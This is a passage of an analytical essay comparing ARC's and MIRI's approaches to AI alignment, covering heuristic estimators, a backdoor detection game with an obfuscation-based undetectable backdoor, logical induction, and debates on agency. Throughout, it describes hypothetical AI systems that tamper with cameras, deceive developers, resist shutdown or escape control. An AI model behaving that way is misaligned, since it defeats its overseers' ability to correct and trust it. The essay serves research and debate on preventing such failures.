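Matolcsi also objected that when a model solves problems with a Python interpreter or a web search, its success depends partly on how the interpreter works and what is on the web. ARC again answered that the explanation needs to include only the knowledge in the model, but he couldn't see how such an explanation would account for the model's real success rate rather than the model's beliefs about it. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC does want to explain the real success rate, and that it would learn facts such as "the calculator gives accurate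 results" from data and take them as given when analysing the model.

Explanations that refer to goals cause another difficulty. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even though he doesn't know where the food comes from. In a world full of agents, any short explanation will include steps like this. But "the AI system wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" explains the camera image equally well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. He never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

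Small algorithmic networks avoid most of these problems because their tasks and inputs have exact mathematical definitions. Matolcsi accepts them as a warm-up but fears they leave out the questions that worry him most. He would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks doing different tasks, and less impressed by an explanation of a single task. He also thinks ARC has a decent chance of discovering a useful technique along the way.

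Christiano's 2026 reply drops capacity allocation. Since π is now meant to cover all the structure the model has learned, ARC no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. For a chess program, the estimator should be able to predict how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out games would.

This removes the risk of choosing the wrong things to explain, but it requires explaining everything. Christiano acknowledges that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because if ARC can't explain a purely computational system such as the 432-weight network, it can no longer attribute the failure to facts about the world that have no explanation inside the model.

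### Christiano's bet on the cost

Christiano thinks ARC's programme depends mainly on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that a phenomenon takes little more effort to explain than to discover, and he gives this less than even odds. Working by hand, mathematicians have discovered thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, and ARC hopes that gradient descent could find their explanations too.

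The history of mathematics is weak evidence that explanations of trained networks can be found, because mathematicians can choose problems on which they expect to make progress, while ARC has to explain whatever training produces. AlgZoo is evidence against this. Training a 432-weight network takes very little compute, but a group of researchers has put substantial effort into explaining it without success. ARC's bet is on automated search rather than analysis by hand, so this failure doesn't refute it, but ARC has yet to demonstrate an automated search that works on even this network.

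Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which go beyond the second bet. ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training, and he thinks the bet could be settled within 6 to 12 months because it is now specific and falsifiable.

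He suggested an intermediate test when a reader asked about the small neural network that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. ARC would first need a way to estimate White's chance of winning from a given position when both sides move at random, without playing out the games. He thinks this is probably very tractable. ARC would then try to explain from the weights why the network's evaluations correlate with the results of such games. He guessed that succeeding would get ARC about halfway to explaining a large language model.

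### When can a defender detect a backdoor?

An explanation could also be impossible to find from the finished weights alone, if something like indistinguishability obfuscation had scrambled them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out what it implies for hidden triggers. They studied a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some known class. The outputs are 0 or 1.
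2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different output from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The game concerns a particular input because earlier researchers showed that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who has only the model. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ on one input, and the defender couldn't know which was the original.

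A defender with unlimited computing time can win with high confidence exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. If it is 500,000, the defender can win with high confidence only if f and f* differ on far fewer than one input in 500,000.

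The winning strategy is to train new functions on small samples of the given function's outputs, then take a vote of their outputs on the suspect input. If the vote disagrees with the given function, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, so the chance that it includes any input on which f and f* differ is at most one in five. Most of the new functions are therefore trained only on the original behaviour.

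ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why this is less reassuring than it looks. A model that turned deceptive in training corresponds to f*, and a well-behaved model to f. If the two differed often, ordinary training would remove the deception, so ε is probably small enough for the theorem to apply. But the strategy relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model's reasoning determines when it misbehaves. The new models trained as part of the strategy could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

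Christiano and colleagues found a more promising defence for decision trees, which reach an output by reading one input bit at a time. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count how many bits the tree reads on the suspect input and report a backdoor if the number is unusually high. Suppose the tree has 1,000 endpoints and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If f and f* each read fewer than 30 bits of the trigger, more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs would match the trigger on those bits. The two functions would differ on all of these inputs, which would exceed the limit of ε, so at least one of them must read 30 or more bits. Since f does this on fewer than one random input in a million, the function that does it on the trigger is almost certainly f*.

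This defence is mechanistic because it uses the path to the output and never runs the tree on another input. It is close to what ARC wants from mechanistic anomaly detection, but it doesn't extend easily to other functions. For Boolean formulas, a defender could look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but this can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on exactly one input, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before anything unusual appeared. Neural networks might have similar backdoors, with each part behaving normally even when the whole network does not.

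Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express roughly anything a neural network can. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a secret key K for a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and obfuscates a program that computes it. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which works on every other input but reveals nothing about the correct output on x*. The backdoored program uses this key and gives the wrong output on x*. Once the attacker has obfuscated this program too, a defender limited to polynomial time can do only negligibly better than guessing.

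Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this exact construction. But trained networks are already hard to read, so ARC takes seriously the possibility that they contain structure hidden in a less formal way. The proof also suggests a solution, since anyone who has K can calculate the correct output on x* and compare it with the program's answer. ARC hopes that a record of the training run could serve the same purpose as K. It suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender sees all the attacker's computations, but it has not proved that this would be enough. The conjecture by Wu and colleagues about matching every other estimation method assumes a similar record.

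Matolcsi also raised a practical problem with having to watch training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and this stage has often used most of the computing. ARC would have to start building π during this stage, by explaining why the model predicts text well. The explanation would also have to be general enough to convert quickly into an explanation of whatever the model learns later. If a company kept adapting a base model trained years earlier, ARC would have no record of how the model's structure formed. Matolcsi believed that ARC accepted this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

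## How does ARC's way of doing theory differ from MIRI's?

ARC takes scrambled weights seriously, even though ordinary training is very unlikely to produce them, because of a research method Christiano described in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. He looks for training algorithms that can compete with ordinary ones and for which he can't tell any plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. One such story is enough to reject a proposal, even if the story is unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world.

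### Building and breaking

Christiano's work alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to break it. One exchange from the post runs as follows:

1. Proposal: choose plans as in the diamond example, with a model that predicts the camera footage and people who rate it.
2. Failure: the best-rated plan quietly opens a security hole, takes over the cameras and shows a fiction more attractive than any real future.
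3. Proposal: train AI assistants to point out consequences that the raters would miss.
4. Failure: the model also predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. It learned to do so through a search too large to divide into pieces that assistants could redo. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, and developers who use it are back at step 2.
5. Proposal: search only among models of the world that people can understand, with help from assistants.
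6. Failure: the AI system models the world as atoms and reads the camera data directly off its simulation. A model that people could use would need all the same atoms. Adding a concept such as "person" would make it longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave the concept out.

Christiano then noticed that the last story is inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer. But a milder version is still possible, in which the system's concepts are lower-level than ours or alien to us, so he went back to repairing the proposal. When every proposal seems doomed, he looks for a reasonable assumption about the world that would rule out the failures. He also tries to combine the failures into an argument that alignment is impossible, which he would count as a success too.

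In 2021 he guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm with no known failure story. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, rather than on a proof. He also gave about even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

The method is fast because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. ARC admits that the method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". For example, if networks trained on honest answers nearly always stayed honest, for some reason nobody had identified, an inexpensive method that relied on this would work, but ARC would have rejected it without testing it.

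Many people also doubt that we can learn much about real networks from stories about networks that simulate atoms. Christiano replies that he has never seen an alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have a convenient property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part.

### Clearing up confusion about agents

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) of MIRI argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that developers need to understand precisely what problem a system should solve, and precisely why this particular system should solve it. Theorists can start on the first immediately, but the second has to wait until someone designs the system.

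Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical foundation for general intelligence like the one that exists for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a move doesn't follow from the position by necessity, as each step of a calculation follows from the last. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical chess program should play well.

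Much of the confusion MIRI hoped to remove concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the predictor is outside its environment and receives a stream of observations. A real agent runs on hardware inside its environment, so the theory's account of which worlds are possible does not apply to it.

Decisions raise a similar problem. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, although the copy is certain to make the same move. A better theory would have to define what else changes when we imagine a deterministic program doing something it doesn't do. It would also have to define what counts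 as a copy, since the other program might be written in a different language or make the same move only 98% of the time.

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, groups such puzzles under four headings: how an embedded agent should choose, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can pass its goals to a more capable successor, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. Christiano's method of looking for ways a proposal could fail does not apply here, because none of these questions is a proposal for building anything.

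### Probabilities for mathematical statements

MIRI and ARC have both worked on uncertainty about mathematical facts, and Christiano did so before he founded ARC. In 2014 he proposed a way to assign starting probabilities to logical sentences, but Soares and Fallenstein did not find it fully satisfactory.

Ordinary probability theory can't handle this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, since anything implies a mathematical truth. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

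MIRI's best-known answer is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day the market sets new prices, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems.

A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on each day n, in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

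This one criterion has many consequences. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader who never held more than one share could buy below 40 and sell above 60, making at least 20 cents each time with limited risk. A logical inductor rules this out, so the price of every sentence must settle down.

A sentence can refer to its own price, such as one that means "my price today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so buyers profit, but at 60 cents it is false, so sellers profit. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would work. The definition therefore requires their trades to change continuously with the price, which guarantees a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell.

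Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market:

1. List all the efficient traders, adding one more each day.
2. Run each trader with every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, shrinking any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine these into one "trading firm". The kth trader with a budget of $b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the whole firm can never lose more than $2.
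4. Each day, set prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

If an efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and loses at most $2 on everything else. Step 4 prevents the firm from exploiting the market, so no efficient trader can.

In the limit, the prices form a consistent set of probabilities, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The prices also reflect patterns long before proofs are available. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents for large n.

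Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and there are only weak bounds on how long its guarantees take to apply. Some guarantees have no computable bound. Suppose a program could calculate a day by which the price of any provable sentence would exceed 99 cents, and likewise for every other price below $1. The price of an unprovable sentence always settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. An algorithm could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. No algorithm can do this for a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic.

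### Markets compared with heuristic estimators

ARC's heuristic estimator also assigns numbers to unproved mathematical claims, but it works from different information.

| | Logical inductor | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Theorems published so far | A quantity and a set of arguments about it |
| Effect of a good new argument | None until similar arguments have predicted well | Immediate |
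| Guarantee | No efficient trader can exploit it | Error bounds for some random problems, none in general |
| Computing cost | Finite each day, but impractical | Must be efficient |

In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues criticised how logical induction and similar systems treat arguments. If someone noticed the heuristic argument for infinitely many twin primes, a logical inductor wouldn't automatically assign the conjecture a higher probability. It would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well. Mathematicians are in the same position, they noted, because heuristic arguments often seem to work and nobody has formalised why. ARC wants to know what such a reasoner has learned, rather than how it learns. Christiano and colleagues concluded that theories of inductive reasoning might help to set standards for a heuristic estimator but don't themselves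 provide one.

The difference matters for a model with a hidden trigger. Suppose the published theorems state, one input at a time, that the model's output was harmless. Traders who bet that the pattern will continue keep winning, so the market presumably becomes confident about the next input, which is the kind of inference ARC forbids in a mechanistic estimator. The market also includes traders that analyse the model's code, and one of them might find the trigger. But the criterion only rules out unlimited profits, and a trader that wins one bet on a catastrophe makes a limited profit, so the market can meet the criterion even if it misprices that bet.

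Logical induction handles self-reference better than ARC's work does so far. In 2024 ARC tried requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own revisions, but this was difficult because the condition applies the estimator to its own code. Garrabrant and colleagues had already proved a related result for logical inductors, which learn to expect that their probabilities will not change on average. The result holds only in the limit, but ARC has no estimator for which it can prove anything similar across all of mathematics.

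### What counts as progress?

Both groups began by listing the properties a good answer should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected theirs from a literature that goes back at least to 1950, because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. One requirement, that a computer should be able to approximate the probabilities, ruled out an earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues. Logical induction was an advance by the standard of this list because many of the properties followed from a single criterion. ARC took the same approach when it set six conditions for heuristic estimators, but nobody found an estimator that met them.

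In 2025 ARC adopted a numerical test that compares mechanistic methods with random sampling. In a post for ARC, Eric Neyman gives three reasons for preferring this test: ARC has philosophical grounds for thinking that the methods can pass it, anyone can check the result by experiment or proof, and success would help estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

ARC can also fail this test, as it did when sampling methods beat cumulant propagation on 32-layer networks in the public contest. Logical induction has never had a comparable test, because MIRI designed the algorithm for clear proofs rather than speed. MIRI could answer that Shannon's full game tree would have failed such a test too. This is a fair defence of any single idea, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a foundation like Shannon's from an elegant theory that never proves useful.

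People can improve a numerical score without understanding anything new. ARC's contest accounted for this with a separate prize for the most useful idea.

### From worst cases to average cases

The general matching sampling principle covers every possible setting of a network's weights, including the worst. ARC's proofs about estimation mostly cover the average case, where the weights, halfspaces or formulas are random. One exception is its result on the covariance of a sequence of linear operations, which holds for any choice of operations. ARC's unfinished work on trained second layers allows any second layer but averages over random first layers.

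An estimator with an average-case guarantee can still be badly wrong about one network in a billion, and training doesn't pick networks at random. The algorithm for random networks would immediately fail as an alignment proposal by the standard of Christiano's 2021 post, because it could go wrong whenever someone trains the network. ARC instead treats random networks as a starting point.

Mike Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center describes the next step as trying to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. For example, Hilton's circuit that always outputs TRUE is very unusual among random circuits of its shape, but it is typical of circuits that join a random half to its negated copy. The advice π would specify this family of circuits, and the estimator would then need to be accurate only on average within it.

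Someone would have to find the right family for each trained network and a method that works for it. Even small changes to the family have caused difficulty. In 2025 ARC could estimate the overlap of random halfspaces whose directions were spread evenly. It believed it could also handle directions shifted or stretched along a single axis, apart from some details, but it had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary bell curve. The family that describes a trained language model would presumably be far more complicated.

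MIRI made nearly the opposite tradeoff from ARC. Logical induction's guarantee holds against every efficient trader but only in the long run, while ARC's theorems about random networks relate error to computing time, up to unknown constants, but hold only on average. A developer deciding whether to deploy a particular model would need a guarantee that holds for that model and within a limited computing time.

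### What each side could learn from the other

The strongest argument for MIRI's style is that people can't safely delegate a task they can't define. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of asking a highly intelligent system to find good ways to revise its confidence in claims, which would be much riskier for someone who didn't already understand probability theory. ARC's work supports the point, because its central conjecture still depends on the undefined word "mechanistic".

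ARC's advantage is finding out sooner when it is wrong. Christiano also argues that vague stories can be a stage on the way to definitions. Early cryptographers, for example, asked how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise notions of security. He concedes that alignment differs in one important way, since nobody can fully specify a story about the world as a theorist can a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly.

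Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Soares and Fallenstein build on, asked in a comment on *My research methodology* why the history of cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Christiano answered that when systems with security proofs fail, theorists could usually have described the attack in advance. He said the main problem is that people don't prioritize security.

Christiano stops looking for problems with an alignment scheme when he can't think of a plausible way it could fail. Another reader thought that MIRI, before stopping, also wants an argument that the scheme will work, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Christiano saw this as a later stopping point for the same method, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone reached it. The distinction still seems important, because researchers may fail to imagine a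 problem that exists.

Christiano had called egregious misalignment a somewhat strange failure that should be possible to avoid, and Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this optimism. When another commenter pointed out that new bridges seldom fall down even though most conceivable designs would, Yudkowsky replied that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody in alignment can yet do the equivalent. Christiano reworded the sentence but kept his view. He compared such a failure to a computer that starts recording its owner's keystrokes after opening a malicious file, a common problem in carelessly written software that good design should be able to prevent.

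## Is the core difficulty of alignment about algorithms or about agents?

In his comparison with malicious files, Christiano treats misalignment as a fault in an algorithm, which good design could prevent. MIRI's researchers think the problem lies in what capable agents tend to become, whatever algorithm they run on. Both sides fear much the same outcome but disagree about what people would have to understand to prevent it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a model that learns to avoid penalties for bad behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Developers who discovered this would retrain the model, so it has a reason to keep them from finding out, and a powerful enough model might do that by permanently escaping their control. A scheming model with ambitious long-term goals could look even better in tests.

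### The algorithmic view

Suppose someone generates random maths problems from a simple distribution and gives them to GPT-5.6. The model solves most of them. Anyone can measure its success rate by running it, but nobody can derive that rate from the weights. Christiano points out that when physicists and mathematicians face a result this surprising, they nearly always find an explanation that agrees with the measurements. He places the lack of such an explanation for neural networks "at the root of the alignment problem". Because nobody knows why the network works, nobody knows which change in its inputs would make it fail, or can tell from its activations when it has failed.

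On this view, scheming is a regularity in a computation's behaviour and would have an explanation like any other. An estimator with that explanation could predict when the model would turn on its developers. The view is appealing because it requires no theory of what agents tend to become. Christiano claims that ARC's methods would probably work even if all competitive training produced models that seek whatever their training rewards. He expects work on shaping generalisation to fail in that case.

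He also sees no conceptual gap between present and future failures. He thinks a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a reward needs only to become smarter before it might try to take over the US government.

### The agent-centred view

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that being able to complete long projects and having wants are more or less the same thing. He uses "wanting" only to describe outward behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in the real world run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that completes them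 has to keep returning to the same target. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this as the reason evolution kept producing animals that behave as though they want things. Strategies that worked against more kinds of obstacle helped animals survive and reproduce.

The target may not be the one that developers intended. Early humans might have seemed to be trying to have as many descendants as possible, but the later use of birth control showed that people wanted things that used to lead to descendants, such as good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Soares expects a trained AI system to pursue a similar mix of goals that were correlated with success in training. If its developers notice and try to shut it down, they become an obstacle to those goals, and the system is very good at removing obstacles.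 It could therefore resist correction without any separate cause, such as a drive to survive.

Goals can also change. People sometimes decide that their values are wrong and try to acquire better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in another supplement, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, that AI systems will not by default change themselves in ways people would like. A system that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care about becoming a system that does. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* adds that even if developers had instilled some vaguely humane goals, the system might reflect and discard them "in an afternoon". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system's behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it will pursue once it is much more intelligent.

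If they are right, a perfect explanation of a model today might describe a model that has not yet acquired its dangerous goals. Christiano's approach would then have to predict how the model will change as well as how it behaves now.

### What a chess estimator would capture

Soares and Christiano both use chess as an example. Soares argues that a program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the board towards checkmate, and in that sense wants checkmate. One reader objected that such a program does nothing if the opponent tips over the board or refuses to move its pieces. Soares can accept this because he treats wanting as a matter of degree, and the program overcomes obstacles only on the board.

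The estimator Christiano hopes for would give a program a lower chance of winning when the program isn't "trying", because a full explanation has to include whatever mechanism makes trying lead to winning. It would never report the lack of trying itself. Suppose a program deliberately loses to one opponent, whom it meets once in every thousand games, and wins 90% of its other games. Its overall win rate is then 89.91%. Someone who only counted wins would need about 110,000 games before the typical error was as small as the 0.09-point difference. An estimator that received a position and that opponent's name should return a chance of winning close to zero without playing any games.

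An estimator could therefore measure much of what Soares means by wanting, without researchers first having to define an agent. They would choose an outcome and a range of obstacles, then estimate how often the system reaches the outcome despite them. If the outcome were "the system is still running an hour after its operators tried to switch it off", a high estimate would show that the system resists correction.

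But a low chance of winning may only mean that the program plays that kind of position badly. Researchers could tell inability from unwillingness only by asking what would make the program win more often. Christiano expects a good explanation to identify changes that would make a program less likely to give up.

A harder problem is that people have to choose which outcome to estimate. Soares expects the system's real goals to be unplanned, so nobody may think to ask about them. A program that plays chess for its own sake and one that plays well to stay in use could have the same chance of winning from every position. They would differ only in situations where winning no longer kept the second program in use, so an estimate would show the difference only if someone included those situations.

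Christiano's question about what an investigation would reveal fails if an AI takeover prevents any honest investigation. So he would also ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but that the approach would still be far from bulletproof.

### Would explanations keep up with the model?

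Soares criticised ARC's approach in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), while warning that he might be misrepresenting the plans he discussed. He described a scheme for eliciting latent knowledge in which developers train a reporter alongside the main model, use it to detect when the model starts to consider deception, and then remove that tendency with gradient descent.

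Soares expects this to fail at what he calls the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. He gave two main reasons:

- The new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Human knowledge exploded through culture, with little help from genes. Developers might then have no quick way to correct the system with gradients.
- The system's concepts might become unreadable. Imagine someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and gets good at decoding what they see. The same tools would be of little use on a brain that had started to reason about topology.

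A reporter that did keep up would have to understand an alien mind, so it would itself be a very capable system that someone had to keep honest. Soares set similarly demanding conditions for interpretability in general. The tools would have to work on difficult concepts after the turn, the system's design would have to let people aim it at a concept of their choice, and people would have to understand it well enough to do so. He supported the research but doubted that it would meet any of these conditions.

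Christiano answered that ARC intended the reporter to change along with the model, rather than to point a finished reporter at an alien mind. ARC assumes that it has a good reporter before a step of gradient descent and asks how to get a good one after that step. He had also considered several other sources of abilities and found some real problems, but none that ruled out the approach. ARC already checks its proposals against imagined systems that reason through long chains of logic, or that keep learning by trial and error after deployment. He found the sharp left turn too vague to work on, so he asked Soares to describe a specific kind of computation that would defeat the approach. Another researcher replied that making the problem concrete might itself be the hard part. Christiano said that every existing alignment strategy already fails for reasons people can describe, so nobody had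 seen one fail only because of a sharp left turn.

His reply deals with the unreadable concepts better than with the new sources of ability. Updating a reporter after each gradient step misses what a system learns without changing its weights, for example by writing notes and reading them later. ARC could treat the notes as inputs, and an estimator that worked for all relevant inputs would then cover them. But someone would have to predict what kinds of notes a system might write over months of work, and ARC has barely started to study realistic inputs.

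Christiano discussed this problem with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in December 2022. Alfour imagined people using an AI assistant to oversee an AI planner. They can judge plans that run for about a day, but the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which they approve. Christiano asked how the planner could learn to plan that far ahead without the assistant learning to do so too. In the simplest version of his scheme, both are parts of one network and learn from the same data. If the planner finds a useful technique on the internet, the assistant has access to it as well.

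Alfour's deeper worry was that the network would become a small part of a larger system of tools, notes and other AI systems, and that this system would drift towards goals of its own, much as human culture has moved away from maximising descendants. Christiano agreed that a network with only pencil and paper can reason in ways that are qualitatively different from anything that happens inside the network. The combination could even try to disempower humanity without the network containing any representation of that plan. This is a serious concession for a programme that starts from the weights, because an estimator would have to analyse the network and its tools together.

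Christiano still didn't think that people had to solve this problem themselves. If someone had worried before writing was invented that it would change people's values, the best response would have been to leave the next generations well placed to deal with that change. He expected aligned AI systems to handle such changes better than people by the time the changes became severe.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argue that any AI system able to solve alignment would have to understand so much about how intelligence works that it would be smart enough to deceive its developers, who couldn't tell a correct solution from a trap. This is a strong objection to trusting an unaligned system with the work. It is weaker against Christiano's version, which assumes that people have already aligned the first system, but MIRI finds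 that assumption the hardest to believe.

### Which behaviour serves people?

An estimator could predict a model's behaviour perfectly without showing whether that behaviour was good. A reader of *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it works for, their intentions, the context and the consequences, rather than a property of the model. Suppose an employee follows a manager's instruction exactly. To judge whether this was good service or negligence, we would need to know what the instruction was for, whether the manager was mistaken about the facts, how other people were affected, and whether the employee could have asked. Most of this information would not be in even a complete map of the employee's brain.

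The reader accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system read data it wasn't allowed to see or took an irreversible action without asking. But the reader objected that people can define such properties precisely only by leaving out most of what they care about.

Answering a similar question, Christiano divides the work into three stages. ARC is currently studying purely computational phenomena, which have exact definitions. It would then study things that people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. Finally, it would study things without a good definition, identifying them as the causes of patterns in observations. For example, the presence of a diamond is whatever normally makes the camera and the pressure plate agree. Christiano has some ideas about why this should work but calls them far from a complete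 story. Another reader pointed out that a mechanism labelled "diamond" might respond to real diamonds, to pictures of diamonds, or to the habits of the people who labelled the training data.

More varied observations could help to separate these possibilities. For example, a picture of a diamond wouldn't press on a plate as a real diamond would. It is much less clear that the approach could identify what the manager wanted. A manager's instructions are caused by habit, haste and misunderstanding as well as by the purpose the manager would endorse, and we could find all these causes without learning which of them an employee should serve.

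In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Mike Winer says that the plan's most neglected part, choosing what to align a model to, requires a mathematically defined function that gives a score to a model's outputs, or perhaps to states of the world. The function could be slow and impractical. Since no concise set of rules captures morality, Winer describes the best current plans as a mixture of two ways of deferring to people:

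- Corrigibility, in his usage, means deferring to the user's actual future self. More broadly, a corrigible system lets people correct it.
- Indirect normativity means deferring to the model's guess about what some idealised future self would want.

Winer prefers a modest version of indirect normativity to one that consults an imaginary committee of great minds. In the modest version, the AI system would follow its user's current preferences in helping them stay safe and learn about the world, and would leave hard questions to the user's future self.

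This requires what Winer calls decoupled feedback, because a system can earn a good verdict by influencing the judge. Suppose two assistants each help someone choose a job. One finds out what the jobs are like, while the other steers its user into the job that is easiest to arrange and then spends a year persuading the user to love it. Both users end up equally satisfied, so the assistants get the same score if it is based on their users' later verdicts. Winer regards this as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle. He suspects that if the tools work at all, they could be used to train a model towards either target, but ARC won't be able to test this for years.

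Soares also wrote, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), that working out how to aim a highly capable system at anything looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. He would count it as an enormous advance if someone could build a system that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simpler target than truthfulness because it is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, while truthfulness depends on what is in the operators' minds. He thinks a corrigible system is plausibly much easier to build than one that acts on humanity's idealised wishes. But choosing a simpler target doesn't solve the problem of keeping a system aimed at it as its abilities grow, and his argument about obstacles suggests that skill at long projects will work against corrigibility.

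MIRI and ARC therefore both postpone answering the reader's objection. That is defensible if the immediate aim is to avoid a takeover, since nearly everyone would count a takeover as a failure, but it is harder to defend for a system that has to act well on people's behalf for years.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Researchers can test the link Soares draws between long projects and wanting. They could give increasingly capable systems long tasks with obstacles, including an order to stop, and measure how often each system works around that order. If systems completed projects lasting months and still stopped whenever their operators asked, that would be evidence against his claim.

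If a current AI system stops when asked, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not accept that as reassurance about much more intelligent systems, because they think early behaviour reveals little. Their position is coherent, since a system waiting for a better opportunity would also stop when asked. But it means bad behaviour today supports their view more than good behaviour could weaken it.

Christiano proposed a more informative experiment to Alfour. Researchers would give a system an overseer so weak that the system could learn to overpower it, then see whether the system behaved well until it could take over and did so with no earlier failed attempts. He was almost certain that researchers could study cheating for reward in the laboratory before it became catastrophic. He put the chance at better than even for deceptive alignment, if that problem arises at all. One difficulty is that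 language models learn from text written by people, so they may behave well under any overseer up to human level and fail only beyond it.

ARC could also test whether an explanation stays accurate when a network gains new abilities. It would build the explanation during training, let the finished network learn from notes or tools, and check whether the explanation's estimates were still accurate. But the test requires a network that ARC has already explained, and ARC hasn't yet explained even a network of 432 weights.

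Even clear results would help only if someone could act on them. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress the difference between having a warning sign and being able to do something about it. Christiano shares this concern.

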